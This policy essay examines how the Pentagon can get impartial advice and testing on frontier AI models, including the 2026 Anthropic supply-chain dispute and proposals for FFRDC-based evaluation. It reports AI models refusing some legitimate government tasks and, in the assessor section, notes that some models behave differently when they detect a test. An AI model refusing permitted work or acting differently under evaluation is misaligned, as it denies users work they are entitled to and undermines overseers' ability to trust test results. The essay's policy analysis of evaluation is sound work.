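Running a large model through thousands of tests takes a lot of computing power, and the lab could delay the tests by giving its chips to paying customers first. A contract could guarantee the unit a share of computing power, but a growing lab short of chips would have a good excuse for falling behind on that commitment.

This problem is easier to solve than the others. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's May 2026 agreements put systems from OpenAI, Google and other companies inside its classified networks. The unit could run its tests there, on computers that the lab's managers do not control. The choice of cloud provider would still matter, because Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. The unit should avoid a provider that would profit from its findings, or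 at least encrypt its test results.

#### The parent's interest

Even if all of this worked, the lab would still own the unit and benefit from a favorable report. Under Delaware law, directors of a wholly owned subsidiary are ordinarily expected to manage it for the benefit of its parent. The unit's charter would therefore have to put accurate advice first, and the agreement with the Pentagon would have to let it enforce that duty.

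Even without instructions from the lab, the unit's staff would know that the lab owned it, and they might reasonably worry that a damaging report would make the lab less willing to renew the arrangement. Ramo-Wooldridge's missile advisers had a similar problem after their group became a subsidiary of a company that sold missile parts.

The separation would therefore be only partly effective. The Pentagon could require it by contract, and a lab would probably accept separate staff, files and pay for a small unit. The lab would be much less willing to let outside directors decide who could see its unreleased models. Inspectors could check the board, the share register and the access logs, but they would have trouble detecting an informal call from the lab's chief executive to the unit's head.

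Such a unit could explain a model but should not approve it, because the rule against judging one's own product would still apply. Its engineers could tell the Pentagon how the lab tested the model, which failures the lab knew about and what had changed since the last version. Officials can check much of this information.

### The labs' government divisions

The labs' existing government divisions are organized for sales. OpenAI (2025) announced OpenAI for Government in June 2025 to consolidate its work with public agencies. The division offers models, hands-on support and, for some customers, custom models for national security. It also offers information about future products so that agencies can "anticipate new ways to apply our tools". Officials might find that information very useful, but its stated purpose is to help them use more of what OpenAI sells.

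OpenAI's first Pentagon contract went to a separate legal entity, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. A company may set up such an entity for ordinary reasons, such as limiting liability or keeping government accounts separate, and the announcement of the division mentions no independent board or firewall.

The other labs' arrangements are similar in purpose. Google has a public-sector subsidiary that sells its cloud and AI products. TRT World's *Pentagon awards $200M AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk’s xAI* describes xAI's Grok for Government as a set of products that any federal agency can buy. Anthropic built a separate model, Claude Gov, for national security customers. In early 2026 it was the only model in use on classified networks, according to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, a post on the blog thezvi.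 A separate model can suit classified work better without making the people who assess it more independent.

| Feature | Separate advisory unit | Labs' government divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advises and sells nothing | Sell models and support, and give advice |
| Board | Mostly outsiders whom the Pentagon approves | No known board with a duty to give impartial advice |
| Pay | No shares in the lab | No known ban on shares |
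| Data | Pentagon data stays in the unit | Security rules protect classified data; terms for other data are only partly public |
| Budget | Separate, under a multiyear agreement | Depends on the lab and its government sales |
| Model access | A contractual right to the lab's models | At the lab's discretion |

The July 2025 agreements already combine advice and supply, and OpenAI's update of February 27, 2026 may add evaluation. According to The Intercept, the update includes a heading for the testing, evaluation and refinement of OpenAI's Mission Models, but the government redacted the text below it. If OpenAI does all of that work itself, it helps judge whether its own improvements to the model worked. The Brennan Center describes a wider pattern in which industry leaders help shape the buying, testing and oversight of military technologies in which they have a financial stake.

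Without creating a subsidiary, a lab could give its government advisers a different manager from the sales team, stop linking the advisers' bonuses to defense revenue, and send their test results to the Pentagon before the sales team sees them. These steps would create a firewall with somewhat better incentives than QinetiQ's. The Pentagon could ask for them in the next amendment to each agreement, and they would cost the labs very little.

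## Government power over a supplier it needs

Any large customer could ask a lab for terms like these, but the Pentagon is also part of a government that can ban a supplier or try to force it to deliver. A lab therefore needs some protection from the Pentagon, and FFRDCs already have a modest version of that protection.

### What protects a center from its sponsor

A center can count on an agreement of up to five years, fairly steady support, a formal review before renewal and agreed terms for ending the relationship. These rules protect the center mainly by delaying retaliation. Suppose a center tells the Air Force in the second year of a five-year agreement that a new bomber will cost twice the official estimate. An angry official who wanted to drop the center at renewal would have to wait three years, and may well have another job by then. The official would also have to explain, in a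 formal review, why the Air Force no longer needed cost estimates.

The protection is weak if the sponsor is determined to leave. The sponsor conducts the review and judges its own needs, and no outside body has to agree. The sponsor may not have to wait for renewal, because it approves every task and could approve fewer. Federal contracts also normally let the government terminate for its own convenience. It then pays the costs of winding up but not the profit the contractor had expected.

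Still, the rules are based on the assumption that a departing sponsor will take no further action against the center, and they even provide for another agency to take it over. But when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, the government also tried to stop everyone else it had power over from dealing with the company.

### How the dispute with Anthropic began

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than its commercial terms and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. Both restrictions were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret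 facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In the fall of 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them on different grounds. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. His argument about weapons is technical advice that could change with a better model, but testing a model could not settle his argument about surveillance, because it is partly a view about what the law ought to be.

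On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Amodei and Under Secretary Emil Michael kept trading drafts by email, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

#### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called their concerns understandable, but gave them until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

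The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill defense orders ahead of other customers' orders. It is not clear that the act would have worked against Anthropic. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was such a term. The Pentagon could have replied that the policy was not regularly established, because Anthropic had already rewritten it for military customers.

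Much would also have depended on what the Pentagon ordered. Delivering the existing model without the contractual limits would have required no new work. Retraining the model to refuse less would have been more like making a product that Anthropic did not offer. No court has ruled on these questions, because the government never carried out the threat.

The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second implied that it was essential. They make more sense as bargaining by a Pentagon that wanted the product on its own terms and was looking for the strongest available way to get it.

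#### The bans

Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth told defense contractors to stop doing any business with the company. On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

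Michael had written the four-page memo, dated March 2, that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On March 4, he emailed Amodei a new draft contract and said he thought the two sides were "very close".

### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. The California case covered the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defense procurement law, and the orders from Trump and Hegseth. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three on March 26 while the case continued. Her injunction restored the situation as of February 27, but it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

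On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She had four main grounds.

The first was free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic mainly for criticizing it in public. Private negotiations had been respectful for months, and nobody at the Pentagon had recorded any concern about the supply chain until the dispute reached the press. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology in his announcement, and Michael cited the company's hostility in the press in his memo as a reason the risk had grown.

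Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. This mattered because the memo's main factual claim was wrong. Anthropic cannot reach, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. It cannot see what users ask, and the Pentagon tests each new model before allowing it into service. The government dropped the claim about interference in mid-operation soon after the lawsuit began. Michael made it in a declaration on March 17 but not in his next one, on March 24.

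Lin's third ground was that the designation did not fit the statute. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read this to mean covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. The government conceded that the statute gave no basis for Hegseth's ban on contractors doing other business with Anthropic.

Finally, the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record did not show that anyone had considered one. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

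#### What the judgment left alone

Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled against the company on some claims involving agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. The judgment gives a lab no right to a contract, to renewal or to its preferred terms, but it does protect the lab's business with everyone else and its freedom to explain its position in public.

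The judgment's protection for technical advice is less clear. Lin relied on Anthropic's public statements about a matter of public concern. A good adviser mostly produces confidential reports, and a lab that sent the Pentagon such a report on a model's failures would have a weaker claim to protection.

The government had appealed the March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the other court ruled. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes Lin's final order as a permanent injunction and reports no further action in the California case.

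### The second designation

The other case concerned 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost at every stage.

On April 8, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao declined to suspend the second designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The second designation therefore stayed in force for the months that Lin's injunction blocked the first.

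On September 25 the same three-judge panel upheld the ban 2–1. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao, held that the statute covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. In his view, Anthropic did this by training Claude to decline certain tasks, and its motive did not matter (The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*).

| | First designation | Second designation |
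|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, extraction of data or other manipulation |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Struck down, August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1, September 25, 2026 |

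The majority worried mainly that Anthropic might enforce its contract terms through training. Katsas wrote that the company was "willing and able" to do so, and that a defense system running on Claude might then "fail to engage" when the military needed it. He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its views on AI policy. He also thought the company had received enough notice and opportunity to contest the decision, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

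The evidence for this worry was mixed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that government users had found that Claude refused some tasks, but that Anthropic later fixed those problems. Lin had described one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and nothing in her record suggested that anyone there thought Anthropic had acted maliciously. The majority also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about it, and Amodei then told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

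Katsas was right, though, that Anthropic could use training to enforce a limit that it could not police after delivery. The Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. But his reading could apply to every lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests.

Henderson made a similar objection in her dissent. She wrote that under the ruling, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, not with an American company that openly built safety restrictions into its product.

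#### What has happened since

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The contractors' reaction seems somewhat inconsistent with that claim, since several trade associations had told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

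The court had not announced a decision by late November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample for such a prediction.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, the measure that mattered most for military work. It cannot use the California orders to restrict contractors' unrelated business or civilian agencies' purchases.

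### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is a democratic one, that the people accountable for the war should decide whether a lawful use of AI is wise. Voters choose the president, who appoints the secretary of war, and Congress writes the laws and controls the money, but nobody elected Amodei. AFPI, a conservative think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Joel Thayer of AFPI accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems and then keeps a "private veto over lawful operations".

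A commander planning an operation also needs to know what the software will do. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception to one of the restrictions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any other role in operational decisions, but even an occasional phone call seems a poor arrangement during a missile attack. The Pentagon also buys from many suppliers, and if each set its own conditions, officials could struggle to know which rules applied to a system built from several companies' parts.

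Anthropic's side rests on the more ordinary principle that a seller may decide what to sell. Amodei accepted that the military makes operational decisions and said that his exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas" (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). The company's lawyer told the D.C. Circuit in May that the government could decline to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

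These two positions conflict less than the rhetoric suggested. A company can decline to supply a weapon, such as land mines, without taking away the Pentagon's authority to decide how to fight. The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere, but it is not obviously a reason to punish the company for offering them.

The argument is harder to make when the government has no other supplier. If only one lab could reliably detect incoming missiles, its private board would in effect set national policy through the lab's terms of use. Most people would then want the government to have some power to override those terms. But Congress could grant that power openly, with compensation and limits, and the accountability argument seems to support giving the decision to Congress at least as much as to a secretary who sets a deadline. Hegseth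 told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, so their dispute was not such a case.

Requiring that uses be "lawful" is also a limited safeguard, because executive branch officials initially decide what the law allows, sometimes in secret, and courts may not review a surveillance program for years. A vendor's restriction can act as a check in the meantime, but an inconsistent one, because it depends on which company holds the contract and what its leaders believe.

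### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced a classified agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept its own limits, including bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons.

OpenAI's limits take a different form from Anthropic's. The contract language it published ties them largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. For example, its model may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added a term that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

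OpenAI also relies on technical controls. It runs its models in the cloud, keeps its own safety filters and has employees with security clearances involved in the work. Amodei called these arrangements "safety theater" in a message to his staff, although he was writing about a rival on the day he lost the Pentagon's business. OpenAI's controls arguably have more practical force than Anthropic's did, because Anthropic had only a contract and no way to see how the military used its model.

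The D.C. Circuit's ruling is a problem for that approach. Katsas objected to limits that a supplier builds into the product, and a filter that blocks requests is such a limit. OpenAI's controls may last only as long as the Pentagon accepts them.

This is why the phrase "minimal refusal rates" drew attention when The Intercept published it. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the phrase comes from drafts that the government released by mistake. If so, the drafts are evidence that someone proposed the phrase during negotiations, not that OpenAI accepted it. Outsiders cannot verify this from the heavily redacted contracts, but the account deserves some weight because two parties with different interests agree on it.

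### Buying from several labs

The Pentagon has a much gentler way to defeat a vendor's restriction, which is to have other vendors. A limit on what the military does with AI holds only if every capable supplier insists on it. Suppose each lab has an 80 percent chance of refusing a certain use, and the labs decide independently. The chance that all of them refuse is:

- with one lab, 80 percent;
- with four labs, 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 percent;
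- with eight labs, 0.8⁸ ≈ 17 percent.

The Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks in 2026. The labs watch one another, so their decisions influence one another. After the government punished the first lab to refuse, the chance that the next would refuse presumably fell. Pressure from employees could make refusal more likely, and staff at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But with this many suppliers, even a fairly strong shared reluctance may not stop a particular use.

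A lab also has less reason to refuse a use when it is one of eight suppliers than when it is the only one, because its refusal no longer prevents the use. It loses the contract and the military gets the capability anyway, perhaps from a less careful company. The lab's managers could sincerely oppose the use and still conclude that refusing would achieve nothing.

A lab's remaining leverage comes from the difficulty of switching to another supplier. The Pentagon needed about six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, and during that time it still depended on a company it had called a threat. The next switch should be quicker as the department gets used to running several models side by side.

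Buying from several labs limits each one's leverage over the government only while their products are close substitutes, so a lab that gets ahead can regain leverage. In April 2026, while the second designation was in force, Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at cybersecurity. The White House discussed working with Anthropic on it, and, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

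The labs could hold to a limit more easily if they all agreed on it, but competitors who jointly refuse to sell on certain terms risk an antitrust case. Congress could write the same limit into law for everyone, which would also answer the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives.

Having several suppliers is mostly good for taxpayers, because it lowers prices and reduces the risk that one company's failure disables a military system. A government with good alternatives also has no need to threaten a supplier. But competition leaves a lab less free to refuse. Its effect on the lab's technical candor is uncertain, because a lab that fears replacement has more reason to hide its model's faults, but its rivals have more reason to point them out.

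### Contract protections modeled on sponsoring agreements

A lab could ask for some of the protections a center gets: notice, a hearing, an orderly transition and fixed terms. These safeguards must bind the government, so the binding test is reversed. Someone must be able to impose the protections on the Pentagon, the Pentagon must be willing to buy under them, and a court or Congress must be able to act on a breach.

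#### Notice

The agreement could require the Pentagon to give a lab 60 days' written notice, with reasons, before excluding it for any cause other than an emergency. This would have helped in 2026, when Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. With notice, it could have quickly corrected the claim about remote interference.

The Pentagon could accept this with little disruption, since it took 180 days to remove Claude anyway. The emergency exception is the weak point. Section 4713 already provides for notice and a response, but Hegseth invoked an "urgent national security interest" and acted at once. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic complains in its petition that the majority treated procedural failings as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed Hegseth's mind. By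 that reasoning, notice matters less when the official is more determined. A useful clause would define an emergency narrowly, for example as evidence of an actual intrusion, and would make the exclusion lapse after 30 days unless the Pentagon then gave full notice.

#### A hearing

Review by the same people who made a decision is worth little. On April 17 Anthropic asked the Pentagon to rescind the supply chain risk designation (MLex, *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*, 2026). The department reaffirmed it on June 3 (Foretek, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, 2026). By then the government had given up its main technical claim in court.

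The hearing should therefore take place before the decision, and someone outside the office negotiating the contract should conduct it. An administrative judge with a security clearance and a technical adviser could hear both sides within a month. A research center has no protection this strong, because its sponsor conducts the review itself.

The Pentagon would probably resist letting an outsider overrule it on national security. It might accept an outsider who only made findings of fact, which the secretary would have to answer in writing. The secretary would remain in charge but would find it much harder to rely on a plainly false claim.

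#### A transition period

Anthropic got a transition period, but it was meant to protect the Pentagon. Hegseth told the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. Meanwhile, the Pentagon barred other contractors from using the same product.

A fair clause would bind both sides. The lab would keep the model running on the existing terms for, say, nine months and help move the work elsewhere. The Pentagon would keep paying and let contractors finish projects that used the model. Both sides would have reason to agree, since the clause would protect the military from suddenly losing the model and the lab's partners from a sudden ban. Amodei had offered much of this without a clause.

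The continued payments would matter little to a company of Anthropic's size. The orderly exit would help the company more, because customers who see the Pentagon leave calmly have less reason to leave themselves.

#### Fixed terms of use

The agreement could list permitted and excluded uses and fix the list for its whole term, so that the Pentagon could not demand a change midway and the lab could not add a restriction because its leaders disliked a particular war. Any exceptions would be in the text, so nobody would have to call the company during an operation to ask for one. The lab would also disclose every kind of military request it had trained the model to refuse, and the Pentagon would test for undisclosed refusals before accepting the model.

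This would meet the Pentagon's practical concern about as well as "all lawful uses" does, because commanders would know in advance what the model would and would not do. It would not satisfy the principle Hegseth was defending. His January order requires the broader language in every contract, so he or a successor would have to change the order, or Congress would have to override it.

The term should be shorter than a center's. Five years makes sense for a laboratory that builds up knowledge of satellites over decades. But an AI supplier can fall behind within months, and a long guarantee would protect a lab whose product was no longer any good. One or two years would give the lab some security while limiting that risk.

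#### An exit limited to leaving

None of these terms would have stopped the broadest measures of 2026, because Trump and Hegseth did not act under the contract. A Pentagon contract can provide for damages if it is breached, but it cannot easily waive powers Congress gave the secretary, and it does not bind other agencies. The most valuable protection would be a rule that a government customer who dislikes a supplier's openly stated terms may only decline to buy or renew.

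Only Congress can make such a rule reliable. It could amend section 4713 so that a restriction the supplier disclosed before the sale does not count as manipulation. The Pentagon would keep its full powers against hidden restrictions, sabotage and foreign control. It could still refuse any product containing a limit it disliked and tell contractors not to put that product into weapons. If officials went further, a court could set the measure aside under the statute without deciding whether they had acted out of anger at the company's statements to the press.

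## Placing independence in outside assessors

Even if the Pentagon may only buy or decline a product, it still has to know whether the product is any good. Most safeguards are meant to make the lab a better judge of its own models by limiting its profits, its sales or its advisers' contact with its sales staff. The alternative is to leave the lab's business unrestricted and require the outside assessors who judge its models to be impartial.

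The lab would keep its investors and customers, and it would keep competing. It could still send the Pentagon its risk forecasts, and officials could treat them as a seller's opinion. But before the Air Force relied on a model to identify vehicles, someone with no stake in the sale would test it and report the result. A lab should find this much easier to accept than a ban on selling. However, assessors also have funders, clients and ambitions that could bias them.

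### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor's independence depends mainly on who pays it, who chooses it, what it can see and who may publish its findings.

As at an FFRDC, payment matters because an assessor that depends on one lab's money may hesitate to offend it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic accepts that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it. Its first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, fits that principle poorly. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture could survive without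 the evaluation fee, but it might not want to endanger the larger partnership.

If labs don't pay evaluators, someone else must. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked who would and said that evaluators need a viable business model. Donors or the Pentagon can pay, but evaluators can come to depend on a few large donors, as RAND did, and the Pentagon may want an evaluation to reach a particular conclusion.

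Letting a lab choose its assessor can compromise the assessor's independence as much as letting the lab pay the assessor. The lab can pick a lenient one, and assessors who want more work will notice which firms labs rehire. The Pentagon could avoid this by assigning assessors from an approved list and rotating them.

Access determines which questions an assessor can answer. An assessor who can only query the finished model learns little more than a careful customer would. To find out whether a lab trained the model to refuse certain military requests, an assessor might need the training data, earlier versions of the model and conversations with the engineers. The scope of the assessment also matters. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake a favorable report on a narrow question for an endorsement of the whole system.

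The right to publish protects readers, because if a lab can suppress unfavorable reports, the published ones will make its models look better than they are. For classified military work, the assessor could instead send the full report, without the lab's edits, to the Pentagon and the defense committees in Congress. The assessor should also be free to say what it could not check.

An assessor that meets all four conditions is still no use if it lacks the skill. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, and an assessor that didn't know to look for this could give an honest but worthless approval. The people who know most about such problems often work for the labs, used to work for them or hope to.

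### Executive Order 14409

The government already has a process for testing frontier models before release. President Trump set it up on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, whose text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The process covers only advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and it works as follows:

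1. The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) develop classified tests and a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
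4. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

All of this is voluntary. The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or preclearance. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

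*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that the government may need to keep its test methods secret but thinks it should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. Export controls have long worked that way. She also wants a fixed time limit, written reasons and a right of appeal, so that developers could predict and challenge decisions.

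#### The National Security Agency's double role

The National Security Agency (NSA) helps write the tests, and its director also has the final say, though the order is unclear about what the director decides. After mentioning the threshold at which a model should be designated, the order assigns "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with other officials. That could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model is above it, or both. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit that develops science policy, reads it as giving the director the decision on each model.

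On that reading, nobody outside the government checks the tests or the results. A mistake could delay a harmless model or release a dangerous one without the intended precautions. The NSA also has its own interests. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* stresses that the NSA is a Pentagon intelligence agency. Part of its job is getting into foreign computer networks, so early access to a model that is very good at this could be useful to it, which gives it some reason to set the threshold low. The order provides for limits on how the government uses the models it receives, but the public cannot see them.

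The choice of trusted partners creates another opportunity for favoritism. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration. The government's treatment of Anthropic makes his warning hard to dismiss.

### FFRDCs as testers

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposes giving the testing to FFRDCs. Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, Lincoln Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All four already do AI or cybersecurity work and have secure facilities and cleared staff.

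The case for using FFRDCs as assessors rests on restrictions they already accept. Their agreements limit outside work, so a lab cannot become an important client, and they do not sell models. Few other organizations with the necessary clearances meet both conditions.

The proposal has five steps:

1. **Benchmarks.** The agencies named in the order write the classified tests, as they do now.
2. **Assignment.** A developer volunteers a model. The Pentagon issues a task order to a suitable center, and the developer gives the center access under confidentiality and security terms.
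3. **Testing.** The center runs the tests in an isolated computing environment. It might check whether the model can find and exploit security flaws, and whether its safeguards survive repeated attempts to get around them. It keeps full logs and records of the code it used.
4. **Reporting.** The center sends its sponsor a classified report on its methods, results and the model's limitations. For each standard, it says whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined.
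5. **Decision.** The NSA director uses the report to decide whether the model is covered.

The "undetermined" grade is sensible, because a center forced to choose between yes and no might choose the answer its sponsor preferred. The logs may matter even more, because if the director overruled a center, an inspector general could later compare the decision with the test results.

#### The comparison with cloud security

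Liu takes FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, as a model. Under FedRAMP, an accredited outside assessor tests a cloud provider's security and writes a report, and a federal official then decides whether to accept the risk. Because the assessor cannot approve anything, an agency can leave the testing to outsiders and keep its authority to decide.

The comparison with FedRAMP supports that division of labor better than it supports the assessors' independence. Cloud providers normally hire and pay their own FedRAMP assessors, which is the arrangement Liu wants to avoid. An FFRDC paid by the Pentagon would be more independent of the company under test than those assessors are. It would also be less independent of the government, because it would need its sponsoring agency to renew its five-year agreement, and a commercial assessor needs no such renewal.

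Cloud services are also easier to assess than frontier models. An assessor can check whether a provider encrypts its data and promptly removes former employees' accounts. Assessors have no comparably settled list of checks for whether a model can plan a cyberattack, so the people who choose the tests have more influence over the result. In Liu's plan, the NSA and its partner agencies still choose the tests.

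#### What it would cost

In the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), Liu estimates that the centers would cost roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year, for facilities, hiring and computing, and $20 million to $50 million in each later year. They would start with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year, which works out to between $0.7 million and $3.3 million per evaluation after the first year. The fallback is a smaller one-year pilot.

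Congress limits how many staff-years of work the Pentagon can buy from FFRDCs, so money alone would not be enough. Liu's estimate, which the proposal itself calls very general and hypothetical, is:

| Task | Staff-years per year |
|---|---|
| Running evaluations | 20 to 30 |
| Building secure test systems | 12 to 18 |
| Writing and delivering reports | 6 to 10 |
| Total | 38 to 58 |

The total is at most 1 percent of the current ceiling of 6,053 staff-years, but the Pentagon would have to take those people from other projects unless Congress raised the ceiling.

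The staffing looks adequate if the work arrives evenly. Thirty 30-day evaluations a year come to 900 days of testing, so the centers would be testing about two and a half models at a time, and 30 testers would allow about 12 people per model. But labs often release rival models within days of one another, and if five arrived in the same week, each would get six people.

The FAS plan would be fairly easy to start, because the Pentagon already has agreements with the centers and would not need a new organization. No lab would have to stop selling anything. The plan would not determine whether a model is good enough for a military job, since the order covers only dangerous cyber capabilities. But a center that had built the test systems and learned to use them could assess that too, which may be the plan's greatest value to the Pentagon as a buyer.

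### A national AI laboratory

Another Federation of American Scientists proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, recommends putting the testers outside the Pentagon, in a new FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department. The center would study how to measure what models can do, test them for security problems, and help the department with technical standards and export controls.

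The Commerce Department already has a testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so it could see what the models could do. CAISI can also test in classified settings.

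The main argument for adding an FFRDC is hiring. FAS says that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. An FFRDC can pay more than the civil service. It can also offer researchers time for fundamental work and the right to publish it, which some value enough to leave industry for much lower university salaries.

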